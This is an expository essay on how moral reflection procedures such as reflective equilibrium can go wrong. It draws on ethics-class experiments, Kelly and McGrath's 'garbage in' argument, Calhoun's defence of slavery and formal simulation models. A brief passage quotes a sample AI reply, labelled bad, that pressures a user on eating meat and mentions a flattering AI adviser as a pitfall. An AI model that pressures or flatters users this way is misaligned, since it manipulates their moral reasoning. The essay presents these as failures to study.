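# Pitfalls of moral reflection procedures

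## What a moral reflection procedure is and what makes its result worse

A moral reflection procedure is an organised way of revising one's values. Examples include weighing a general principle against particular cases, asking what a calmer and better-informed version of oneself would want, arguing about a question in a group, and talking through a dilemma with an AI system. People use these procedures hoping to improve their values, but sometimes they end up with worse ones. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because people who agree on exactly how someone changed her mind can still disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

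Marta, an invented student, eats meat most days and wonders whether she should continue. Her philosophy course assigns a ten-page article by James Rachels, "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and offers a link to an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. She reads the article, watches the film, and spends fifty minutes discussing the argument with about twenty other students and a teaching assistant who is vegetarian. That evening she asks an AI assistant whether she should keep eating meat. By Friday she has decided that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and that she will stop.

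Marta's week copies a real experiment, except for the AI assistant. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, split 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups, one studying the ethics of eating meat and the other charitable giving. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

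So a short procedure of this kind can change what people think and, a little, what they do. The researchers could not tell which part of it caused the change. The film was optional. The only assigned reading argued against eating meat, though the teaching assistants presented both sides aloud. Every teaching assistant in the meat group was a practising vegetarian.

### The parts of a procedure

Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides a reflection procedure into a reflection environment and a reflection strategy. The environment is the information, tools, other people and time available to the person reflecting. The strategy is how she uses them, including what she asks, in what order, what she holds fixed and when she stops. Marta's environment contained an article, a film, a discussion group and an AI assistant. Her strategy was to read first, watch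 second, ask the assistant one question and settle the matter within the week.

Gloor's own, much grander example of an environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser and virtual-reality experiments, in which simulated copies of the person grow up in a different family or read the same philosophers in a different order. Nobody can build this, but it describes ideal conditions so that people can better guess what they would conclude in them. He also describes an environment with almost no room for strategy, a tree of yes-or-no questions that assigns people a type of values much as a personality quiz would. Its designer could reliably keep it from producing fanatics, whereas people with more freedom to explore can also go astray. Gloor still suspects that many people, himself included, would refuse the quiz-like environment.

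Reflection strategies also vary. Marta would be using a conservative strategy if she treated some convictions as settled and asked only what follows from them. She would be using an open-minded one if she tried to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. Gloor places actual people between these extremes and thinks neither extreme is wise for most of them.

Gloor distinguishes pitfalls from judgment calls, both of which can affect the outcome. A pitfall is a failure that the person could in principle avoid, even if that is hard in practice. One of his examples is an argument that persuades people by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. A judgment call is a choice that whoever sets up the procedure has to make, that has no uniquely right answer, and that may change the result. Marta, for example, has to choose whether to reflect alone, where loneliness may influence her views,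 or in company, where she may adopt other people's sympathies. She also has to choose whether to read Rachels or a defender of meat-eating first, and the order may matter. If her AI assistant flatters her, however, that is a pitfall, because she could have used one that doesn't.

The line between judgment calls and pitfalls is blurry in places. Gloor lists an adviser's choice of wording as a judgment call and an adviser's subtle pressure as a pitfall, but the choice of wording, which no adviser can avoid, can shade into pressure, which advisers can avoid. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether AI models keep to written rules for their behaviour, contains two sample replies to almost exactly Marta's question. The reply labelled bad calls eating meat "absolutely wrong and morally indefensible" and adds that her asking shows she already sees the problem. The better reply explains why some people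 become vegetarian and why others think it acceptable to eat animals that farmers have raised well, and suggests that learning how food is produced may help her choose.

Gloor also raises an objection to counting pitfalls at all. If a person can avoid a failure, perhaps it counts only against reflecting badly and not against reflection itself. He answers, with some hesitation, that people make mistakes when they reflect and cannot plan as though they didn't. That seems right for anyone deciding how far to trust a procedure, since she has to account for the mistakes she would probably make while using it.

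### Considered judgments, reflective equilibrium and idealized values

Philosophers usually admit only considered judgments into the procedure. This standard filter comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes when she knows enough to judge well, is in a fit state to do so (not frightened or upset, for instance) and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Marta's view that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun passes easily, but her view that hurting pigs hardly matters does not if she forms it while waiting to buy a bacon roll. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give a less comfortable example. Their invented deliberator, Oona, believes that the American economic system is unjust but sets the belief aside because she suspects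 that she holds it only out of envy of the superrich or because she does not understand how the system works.

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's principles and considered judgments fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. The term also refers to the method of reaching that state. To reach a narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match her initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. For example, Marta might notice that she condemns cruelty to dogs but accepts eating pork, adopt the principle that people owe kindness to pets, and stop there because the principle fits both judgments.

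To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and whatever else she believes that bears on the question, such as what biologists have learned about pigs. Suppose she reads Rachels's argument that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and her principle about pets begins to look like a rule made up to justify eating pork. She then has to either drop her judgment about pork or keep it and find a better principle, and the method does not determine which. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, so in practice people only get nearer to a wide equilibrium.

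Idealized values are the values a person would hold after reflecting under specified better conditions. In Gloor's version, she is "perfectly wise and informed". Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates why such values matter with someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but who would love it. His present lack of desire is a poor guide to what would be good for him. Similarly, Marta's idealized values are what she would care about if she knew exactly what happens on farms, had lived for a year without meat and knew how her family would take it. She can only estimate them, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any hypothetical self has the authority to settle what she should value. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky still uses the idea in his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which appeals to what people would want if they were more the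 people they wished they were.

### Four meanings of "worse"

Someone who thinks that Marta's week left her with worse values could mean any of four things.

A moral realist believes that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. By the **truth standard**, Marta's result is worse if it takes her further from the moral truth. A coherent result can still be worse by this standard because, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä explain, false beliefs can support one another just as well as true ones.

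An idealizing subjectivist thinks that what a person should value depends on what she would value under better conditions. Carlsmith sketches this view in *Subjectivism and moral authority*, where what someone should do depends on her own patterns of care and concern, "suitably idealized", and not on an objective moral reality. By the **idealized-values standard**, Marta's result is worse if it takes her further from what she would endorse under those better conditions.

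The **starting-values standard** needs no theory about the nature of morality. People apply it whenever they fear that an experience will turn them into someone they would now dislike. But it requires deciding which starting values count, since on Monday Marta believed both that cruelty for pleasure is wrong and that her grandmother's Sunday pork was one of the good things in life.

Finally, by the **process standard**, a result is worse if she reached it in a way that does not respond to reasons, even if her new opinion is true.

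These verdicts can differ if the story changes. Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat really is wrong, that a fully informed Marta would refuse it, and that on Monday she cared more about the Sunday pork than about any pig.

| How the week ends | Truth | Idealized values | Starting values | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachels's argument convinces her and she gives up the meat | better | better | worse | sound |
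| She gives up the meat because she admires her teaching assistant | better | better | worse | faulty |
| A false report, from a source she has good reason to trust, persuades her that the farms are humane, and she eats on with a clear conscience | worse | worse | no worse | sound |

The truth and idealized-values columns agree here only because of the example's assumptions. A classmate might have the same week as Marta even though he would not care about factory farms if he knew everything about them. If he gives up meat, the realist counts it as progress, as with Marta, but the subjectivist has to count it as a mistake. If eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible, every entry in the truth column reverses, while the process column stays the same.

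### Judging with the values one already has

Nobody can look up whether a moral conclusion is true. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. They reasoned that good reflection should therefore move students in that direction if it moved them at all. The gap between 29% and 43% is consistent with good reflection, but a reader who thinks those philosophers are mistaken could take it as a measure of indoctrination.

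Anyone who judges a procedure's result does so with the values she already has, so a correct but surprising conclusion can look wrong to her. Gloor mentions Jeremy Bentham, who in the late eighteenth century called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, argued in an unpublished essay for decriminalising homosexual acts, and insisted that the suffering of animals counts. A contemporary who judged these conclusions by the moral opinions of the day would have had many reasons to think Bentham's reasoning had gone wrong.

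The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that many people who taste it would abandon all their other values to get more. Someone who ate it might feel that he had discovered a moral truth about candy, but everyone else would suspect that something was wrong with how he came to believe it. A feeling of insight therefore doesn't distinguish his case from Bentham's.

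If we set our present values aside altogether, we would have nothing left to judge the result of reflection with. Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's case of a person whose beliefs are in reflective equilibrium and include the belief that he should kill people at random. Anyone who calls this a failure rightly relies on her own moral convictions to do so.

A workable position gives existing convictions weight but allows them to be revised. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions as "provisional fixed points". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catherine Elgin grants initially tenable commitments a presumption in their favour, which good reasons can overturn. Michael DePaul's more radical version gives them no priority, to leave room for a moral conversion. If Elgin is right, a conflict between Marta's new view and her old ones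 is some evidence of a mistake, and how much depends on the old view. Marta had never examined her habit of eating pork, so a conflict with it is weak evidence. If she had concluded by the end of her week that pain does not matter, she would have had strong reason to look for an error.

### Checking the process

Looking for the error means examining how Marta reached her conclusion. A process responds to reasons if it would have produced a different conclusion had the case for the original one been weaker, and the same conclusion had only irrelevant things been different. An invariance test checks the second condition by changing something morally irrelevant and seeing whether the conclusion stays the same. Marta could ask whether she would have reached the same conclusion if her teaching assistant had eaten meat.

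Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, included comparisons of this kind in a second experiment, with 944 students. They showed the film in only half the discussion groups and used teaching assistants with a variety of diets, to separate the effect of the reading and discussion from the effects of the film and the teacher's own commitments. Such comparisons cannot show whether eating meat is wrong, but separating these effects does not require settling that question.

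The bad reply in *SpecEval* may reach a true conclusion, but it fails an even simpler check. It says that her question proves she already sees the problem, and that claim would put just as much pressure on someone who wondered whether it is wrong to eat bread.

Realists and subjectivists can both use this standard without first settling which of them is right. For a realist, if Marta's belief depends on something unrelated to the moral truth, such as her teaching assistant's charm, then the belief is true only by luck, if it is true at all.

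The subjectivist's reason needs more defence. Sobel reports an objection by the philosopher David Enoch, who compares idealizing a person's attitudes to putting a fresh battery in a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct. So if Marta's own attitudes make things valuable for her, Enoch sees no good reason to prefer her informed attitudes to her current ones.

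Sobel answers with the example of someone who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. She will cleanse her palate between tastes, vary the order, and make sure that toothpaste is not affecting the first spoonful. Only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite, but a verdict influenced by toothpaste is still a bad one, because it is not a response to the ice cream. Sobel is writing about what is good for a person, though he believes the argument extends to reasons for action. It also fits Marta's case, since a decision she makes because of someone's charm is not a response to anything about animals or her family.

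Gloor makes a similar case for aiming at idealized values when one is unsure about metaethics, the study of what morality is. If there is an objective moral truth, idealized values will with luck match it, and if there is none, they still matter to the person who has them. However, Marta would have to estimate what a perfectly wise version of herself would think to apply that standard, while she can check her process just by looking at what happened during the week.

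The process standard still requires some moral assumptions. Kauppinen and Hirvelä list influences that psychologists have found on moral intuitions, including the wording of the options, disgust unrelated to the case, and whether the harm is nearby or far away. Calling these influences distortions assumes that they make no moral difference, which few people will dispute for wording and distance.

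The film is harder to assess. Rawls would exclude judgments that people make while upset, and the researchers warned students that the footage might upset them. But by Sobel's reasoning, the attitudes that have authority are those based on an accurate understanding of what one is choosing, and a person who has never seen inside a factory farm may lack that understanding. Marta cannot tell from psychology alone whether the film distorted her judgment or informed it. She also needs a view about whether her distress was a reaction to something that matters.

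This standard also provides no way to choose between two careful runs of reflection that rest on different judgment calls and reach different conclusions. Gloor would then call the person's values under-defined, meaning that no fact about her uniquely determines what they are. Nor does the standard assess the quality of the convictions she starts with. The man who believes in killing at random may have reasoned without error from his initial convictions.

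## Bad starting judgments made coherent

Someone can reason carefully from a terrible conviction and end up holding it more firmly. Ivor, an invented man, believes that morality sometimes requires him to kill a stranger at random. He also believes that murder for money is wrong and that every life counts equally. His belief about random killing seems to conflict with the other two, and he might drop it. Then he thinks of a principle that fits all three. It holds that killing someone for a reason treats that person's life as worth less than other lives, so only random killing respects equality. The principle also seems to explain why murder for money is wrong. He adds a theory that people who never face random danger grow cruel, which he takes to explain why anyone has to be killed at all. Giving up his belief in random killing would now also mean giving up a principle and a theory that he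 finds convincing.

Ivor has learned nothing that supports random killing. He has only adopted other beliefs that fit with it, but anyone who measures progress by coherence has to say he has made progress. *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) discusses this worry under its usual name, "garbage in, garbage out".

### Kelly and McGrath's argument

Ivor's conviction comes from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

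1. A method is not enough if someone could follow it without fault and end up with unreasonable views.
2. A person follows reflective equilibrium without fault if she starts from all of her considered judgments, and only those, and reaches a wide equilibrium without making a mistake on the way.
3. Someone could do this and still believe that she must sometimes kill at random.
4. That belief is unreasonable.
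5. So reflective equilibrium is not enough.

Hardly anyone disputes that the belief is unreasonable, so critics attack the other premises. Edward (2022) argues in *Against evil reflective equilibrium* that Rawls's filter for considered judgments gives some protection. Someone who uses the method presumably thinks that people ought to use it, which they can't do while frightened. A rule that one must kill a few people in every crowd would leave hardly anyone calm enough to reflect, so it would conflict with that person's commitment to the method. This may rule out frequent public killing, but Kelly and McGrath's judgment requires killing only occasionally, and Edward wonders in a footnote whether evil principles for very peculiar situations could still be accepted.

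In his 2017 chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight doubts that the belief would survive wide reflective equilibrium. Ivor would have to test his theory of cruelty against what psychologists know, for example. Knight thinks such scrutiny is extremely likely to remove judgments with no rational credibility, and for most people he is probably right.

Ivor might be an exception, though, because he decides for himself what to give up when his beliefs conflict. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson points out that a good argument need not persuade the person who hears it. Some people, for example, cling to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely on the next spin. McPherson says that as a teenager he lost money betting on a probability puzzle against a friend who had just explained the correct answer to him.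 Knight has given a reason to think that people like Ivor are rare, but Kelly and McGrath's argument requires only that such a person be possible.

Knight also objects that the method does not lead Ivor to his belief, since he held it from the start, and that if anything is to blame, it is the life that gave him such a conviction. That is fair about where the belief came from, but the procedure gave Ivor a principle and a theory to support it, and he will be harder to talk out of it.

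Finally, Knight denies that a method has to meet Kelly and McGrath's standard. They had compared moral reflection with science, arguing that if someone held baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studied the flies by the best scientific methods, any opinion that survived would no longer be unreasonable. Knight asks us to suppose that this person believes that God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years and that religion obliges him to disregard all evidence to the contrary. Knight thinks these beliefs would still be unreasonable after the most careful study, so science fails the standard too.

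The example is weaker than it looks, because a student who disregards contrary evidence is not following the best scientific methods. Knight also mentions a difference that counts against his comparison. A political theorist may abandon a firm moral judgment because it conflicts with a principle she finds compelling, but a scientist may not abandon an empirical judgment just because it conflicts with her favourite hypothesis. Ivor faces no contrary evidence comparable to the flies.

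In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) make a better case for a lower standard. A belief can be justified for one person, given the information she has, and unjustified for someone who knows more. They think it is unfair to expect any method to turn arbitrary starting points into sensible results ("garbage in, gold out"). The method need only help a person find and correct the beliefs that are unjustified given her own position. They add that some people's judgments may never reach an equilibrium, in which case the method justifies nothing.

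By this standard, Ivor could be justified in a monstrous belief. Kelly and McGrath's argument then fails, but being in reflective equilibrium becomes a much weaker reason to trust someone's conclusions. If we heard that a stranger had reached it, we would still not know whether to trust his. That is a serious drawback for anyone who reflects in the hope of ending up with better values.

### The conservatism objection

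People with more ordinary convictions face a milder version of Ivor's problem. If they revise their judgments only when two of them conflict, they won't correct an error that fits with all their other judgments. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method seems to be little more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

Beisbart and Brun reply that conflict is only one reason to revise. People also want principles that are simple, precise, broad and usable, and they may have to give up a consistent judgment to get them. Marta could consistently hold that people owe kindness to dogs, cats and hamsters but not to pigs. She would then have a list of animals but no explanation of why they belong on it. Beisbart and Brun limit revision only loosely, by requiring that it not change the subject. For example, someone who denies that promises have any force no longer has a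 theory of promises. However, the desire for simplicity may not correct Ivor's view, since his principle is already simple.

In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), Knight adopts DePaul's radical version of the method, which gives existing convictions no priority. On the conservative version, once a person has listed her judgments and how strongly she holds each one, perhaps a machine could do the rest. On the radical version, she should also look for experiences that make up for gaps in her upbringing. Knight suggests that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. This answers the charge of conservatism, but it also makes a person's early convictions a weaker safeguard against bad arguments.

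### Which judgments to admit

Perhaps Ivor should never have been allowed to start from his judgment about killing. Philosophers disagree about what test, if any, would justify excluding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permissive view that treats intuitions as simply opinions and allows all of them. Rawls allowed only judgments that people make confidently and in good conditions. Kelly and McGrath would also exclude judgments that have no evidence behind them.

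Counting only confident judgments can make a bad start worse. Knight (2006) imagines someone choosing between two principles, P and Q, by checking what each implies about the same ten cases. She agrees with P about all ten, but only hesitantly. She agrees with Q about just one, but is certain about it. If only confident judgments count, one judgment supports Q and none support P. A fanatic with one strong conviction and many hesitant doubts would likewise have to discard the doubts. Knight would include all of these judgments at the start and drop the weaker ones only during reflection, if at all.

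In his later chapter, Knight also rejects the requirement that a judgment be supported by evidence before it can be used. He firmly believes that no fellow citizen should starve when others could prevent it. He can point out that a starving person suffers and dies, but he doesn't think these facts alone are evidence for the moral claim, so the requirement would exclude one of his best judgments. In 2006 he had also excluded judgments that contain errors. He no longer does, because people disagree about what counts as an error and can settle that better while considering everything else. He keeps only the restrictions on circumstances because, he argues, later reflection can expose a contradiction but can't make up for the reflecting person being drunk.

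There is still a strong case for asking for evidence that the starting judgments are credible. Brandt asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Two witnesses whose stories match support each other only if each is at least somewhat reliable. Beisbart and Brun agree that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it, so some of the judgments in the final equilibrium must have credibility that does not come from fitting the others. They would have the person use what she knows about memory, testimony, intuition and so on to decide which of her judgments to trust as she reflects, rather than filter them at the start. For instance, if Ivor learned that he had acquired his conviction during a fever, he would have a reason to drop it that he himself could recognise.

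This doesn't settle whether Ivor's equilibrium justifies his belief. His judgment that all lives count equally presumably has some credibility of its own, and he used it to support the killing. Beisbart and Brun say that it would take a formal analysis to work out how much independent credibility is enough. They also assume that a normal person can tell fairly well which of her judgments are credible, and Ivor is not normal in this respect.

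Defenders of the method can fairly say that every alternative needs starting points too. If no moral conclusion follows from morally neutral facts alone, as Knight believes, then anyone who reasons about morality has to begin with some moral judgment. T. M. Scanlon even holds that apparent alternatives to reflective equilibrium are illusory. McPherson disagrees, because a method could give special authority to certain judgments whether or not the person reflecting holds them. It could, for example, treat "pain is bad on every day of the week" as a fixed point for everybody. Anyone proposing such a method would have to defend the choice of fixed points, but the method is a real alternative. The need for starting points therefore does not show that people should start from their own considered judgments.

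### Whether the method gives any guidance

McPherson's larger charge is that reflective equilibrium is "methodologically irrelevant". He thinks people look for a method in ethics for two main reasons. They want to know whether moral inquiry can succeed at all, given how much people disagree and how easily emotion and self-interest sway them. They also want to settle disputes about how to conduct it, such as how far to trust intuitions about outlandish imaginary cases. But to reach a wide equilibrium, a person has to consider every reasonable argument, including the arguments about which judgments to trust. Each of these disputes then comes up again during her reflection, and the method gives her no guidance on how to resolve it. Recommending that people start from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways would not settle the disputes either, because almost everyone already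 agrees with that but disagrees about which judgments and revisions are reasonable.

Beisbart and Brun answer a similar charge by comparing reflective equilibrium with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists do not have to list the reliable processes for their theory to have content. Likewise, reflective equilibrium has content because it excludes any starting point that is beyond question. This is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of what justification is, but it is much less help to Marta, who needs to know which of her convictions to distrust. Beisbart and Brun say outright that a general theory of justification should not try to tell her, so their position on the practical question is not far from McPherson's.

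McPherson also considers why the method remains attractive. He imagines Hapless, who is certain that suffering does not matter if it happens on a future Tuesday. She could make her views more informed and coherent by her own standards, or she could switch, for no reason that makes sense to her, to views that the rest of us find more sensible. To her, the first change would look like an improvement and the second like an alarming conversion. McPherson grants that this may matter for her own rationality, but he sees ethics as a shared inquiry, like science, in which researchers may ignore the work of cranks even when it is consistent.

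### When a whole society starts from the same error

Ivor is easy to ignore because hardly anyone agrees with him, but many people agreed with John C. Calhoun, a slaveholder and senator from South Carolina. In a Senate speech in February 1837, he called slavery "a positive good". He argued that in every wealthy and civilised society one group had lived off the labour of another, that masters cared for old and sick slaves better than European poorhouses cared for paupers, and that slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital. He also claimed that slavery had improved enslaved people, and each of these claims made the others easier to believe.

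The following year Calhoun told the Senate that abolitionist criticism had forced Southerners to examine slavery more closely. Many of them had once thought it a moral and political evil, he said, but "that folly and delusion are gone". A politician's speech is poor evidence of how he or anyone else reasoned. Still, the change he describes is an adjustment that reflective equilibrium permits. Southerners who thought slavery evil and also defended it held conflicting views, and on his account they resolved the conflict by giving up the better one.

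Rawls's filter would exclude Calhoun's judgment because he profited from slavery. But as McPherson notes, following Kelly and McGrath, it also discounts what oppressed people think about their own oppression, because they stand to gain from its end. Applied strictly in South Carolina, the filter would have excluded the judgments of enslaved people as well as slaveholders. Many of the white people whose judgments remained had grown up hearing the same defences of slavery.

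Agreement is evidence for a view only if people are more likely to agree when the view is right than when it is wrong. Suppose that ten people judge independently and that each has a 60% chance of being right. Each agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the view by 60/40, or 1.5, so ten agreements multiply them by about 58. Now suppose that their upbringing gives each person a 95% chance of approving of slavery whether or not it is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 95/95, or 1, so even a thousand agreements leave the odds unchanged, though they may make the person who asked more confident.

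Someone who accepted slavery in the United States had people nearby who saw it differently. The 1830 census counted about two million enslaved people in the country, but he was unlikely to think he should seek their moral opinions. His bad starting judgment therefore also affected whom he would consult.

Knight's 2006 paper recommends also looking at opinions outside one's own society and trying to explain the differences. Calhoun did both, in a way. In his 1837 speech on abolitionist petitions, he warned that abolitionism had taken hold of the pulpits, schools and newspapers that would form the minds of the next generation in the North. The same kind of explanation applied at least as well to white opinion in South Carolina. Knight concedes that some prejudices will survive even the fullest reflection, and he thinks every other method of justifying moral beliefs has the same limitation.

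## Path dependence

Two people who start from the same moral judgments and consider the same arguments can reach opposite conclusions because they considered the arguments in a different order. Marta, for example, had to choose whether to read Rachels or a defender of meat-eating first. She can choose by coin toss if both orders lead her to the same view, but otherwise the toss determines what she thinks about animals.

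A procedure is path-dependent if, from the same starting point, at least two orderings of the same considerations give different results. Otherwise, it is path-independent.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose Marta is choosing between principle A, that it is wrong to make animals suffer for a tasty meal, and principle B, that people have duties only to other people. Each principle starts with a strength of 1. Rachels's article adds 1 to A, and the defender's article adds 1.5 to B. After reading the first article, Marta adopts whichever principle is stronger, which adds another 1 to it, perhaps because she tells her friends about it and begins to notice whatever supports it.

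| | Rachels first | Defender first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| After the first article | A 2, B 1 | A 1, B 2.5 |
| After she adopts the leader | A 3, B 1 | A 1, B 3.5 |
| After the second article | **A 3**, B 2.5 | A 2, **B 3.5** |

The defender has the stronger argument in this example, but he loses if Marta reads him second. Without the adoption bonus, B wins by 2.5 to 2 in either order. The bonus here is 1, but any bonus above 0.5 would keep A ahead when Rachels comes first.

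An irreversible step does not by itself make a conclusion depend on order. Marta can't unsee the film about factory farms, but if she was going to watch it eventually, and it would strengthen A by the same amount whenever she watched it, the timing doesn't affect her conclusion. Irreversibility matters mainly because it can stop her from correcting a result that did depend on order. In the example, she can still correct it by subtracting the bonus at the end of the week and seeing that B is ahead. She could not do this if adopting A had changed her so much that she no longer understood why anyone finds the defender's argument appealing.

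A result can also depend on the starting point without depending on the path. If A started at 2 and there were no bonus, A would win 3 to 2.5 whichever article Marta read first. Ivor had this kind of problem, since he believed in random killing before he began to reflect.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Nobody measures the strength of principles as Marta does here, but reflective equilibrium, a respectable method, might have something like an adoption bonus. Once a person adopts a principle, she adjusts some of her judgments to fit it, and the adjusted judgments then support the principle. To find out how much this matters, we need exact rules for the adjustments.

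In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) wrote rules for a narrow reflective equilibrium and ran them on a computer. Their model begins with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, the negation of each, and a list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may contradict one another in ways she hasn't noticed, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

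Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on trolley cases, in which someone can save five people at the cost of one:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed on false charges, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. A bystander may turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
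3. A bystander must not shove a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The person in the example starts out committed to sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no view about sentence 4. Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2.

Beisbart and colleagues score her position on three desiderata, each with a maximum of 1. In the formulas, *n* is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting their negations. Here *n* is 4.

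- **Account** measures how closely the theory's content matches her commitments. It equals 1 − (*a*/*n*)². To find *a*, count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no commitment.
- **Systematicity** is high when a few principles have many consequences. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
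- **Faithfulness** measures how much she keeps of what she believed at the start. It equals 1 − (*f*/*n*)², where *f* is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or now denies. New commitments cost nothing.

The achievement function combines the three into a single score:

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1 and represent how much she cares about each desideratum.

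She then picks the theory that gives the highest *Z* with her commitments held fixed, then the commitments that give the highest *Z* with that theory held fixed. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The position she ends at is a fixed point. She always reaches one, because *Z* never falls and there are only finitely many positions. A position with the highest *Z* available to someone with her initial commitments is a global optimum.

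Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas then give these scores:

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial commitments, with the three judgments themselves as the theory | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Initial commitments, with sentence 4 as the theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
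| Commitments revised to fit sentence 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She therefore chooses sentence 4 as her theory and gives up her belief that the bystander may turn the trolley. No further step would improve her score, and the position is also a global optimum.

A small change to the example makes the order of the steps matter. Suppose she cares much more about account, sets the weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and is already considering sentence 4 as a theory. If she follows the published rules and revises her theory first, her best choice is to list her three judgments as three principles. They imply that sentence 4 is false, so she accepts that too, and she stops at a score of 0.975. If she instead first revises her judgments to fit sentence 4, she gives up the judgment about the bystander and stops at 0.994.

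Both runs start from the same sentences, judgments, candidate theory and weights, but they reach different conclusions about whether the bystander may turn the trolley. The run that ends at 0.975 stops at a fixed point that is not a global optimum. To reach the better position, the person reflecting would have to change her theory and her judgments together, and the rules let her change only one at a time.

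Freivogel attributes objections of this general kind to the philosopher Daniel Bonevac and to McPherson, who argue that reflective equilibrium is path-dependent because of the order of operations or because the method leaves open which adjustment to make. The published model removes the first source of path dependence by always revising the theory first. People have no such rule, and some begin with a principle they admire while others begin with a case that bothers them.

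### Ties and dead ends

The second source remains in the model, because two adjustments can have equal scores. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five judgments that are consistent but hard to unify. One principle implies the first three and rules out the fourth. Another implies the last three and rules out the second. She can't hold both principles because they contradict each other.

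With the paper's weights, the best theory at the first step combines one of these principles with a single leftover judgment. There are two equally good ways to do this, and the program chooses between them at random. Over the next few steps, the person drops the leftover judgment and ends up with one principle and three of her original five judgments. By the formulas, both possible endings score 0.992 and are global optima. But a person who reaches one ending accepts the second judgment and denies the fourth, while a person who reaches the other does the reverse, and neither has made a mistake by the method's standards.

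A procedure can lead to a dead end without being path-dependent, because every run from a given starting point may get stuck at the same inferior fixed point. Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments on the same small set of sentences, and 5% of the fixed points were not global optima. When they kept their four example starting points and varied the weights at random, the figure was 12%.

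In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model over a much wider range of weights and sentence pools, and it did less well. In the original version, 25% of runs did not end at a global optimum (chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*). Freivogel and Cacean also built two versions in which the person can change only one sentence at each step. In these, 46% and 65% of runs did not end at a global optimum, and the fixed points were less likely to be global optima when the pool was larger.

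The one-sentence versions are probably closer to how people think, because anyone who reflects on a real question has to work bit by bit. In the original version, the person compares every possible theory and every possible set of commitments at each step. Freivogel and Cacean's *Summary* mentions a reconstruction of one of Thomson's trolley papers that uses 25 sentences, not counting negations. Since a person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view on it, she would have to compare 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments at a single step.

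The largest pool in the study had nine sentences and their negations, and the results varied a great deal with the weights, so they don't show that about half of all human reflection ends in a dead end. Freivogel and Cacean decline to draw general conclusions about how well any version performs. They also suggest letting a person backtrack out of a dead end, which people can do, unlike the simulated reasoners in the study.

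### Whether different people converge

In a 2023 study, Freivogel measured how often ties and different starting points lead to different conclusions. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two different starting points, making 26,000 setups. He then considered only the best outcomes, global optima in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Just over half of the setups (13,621) could reach at least one such outcome.

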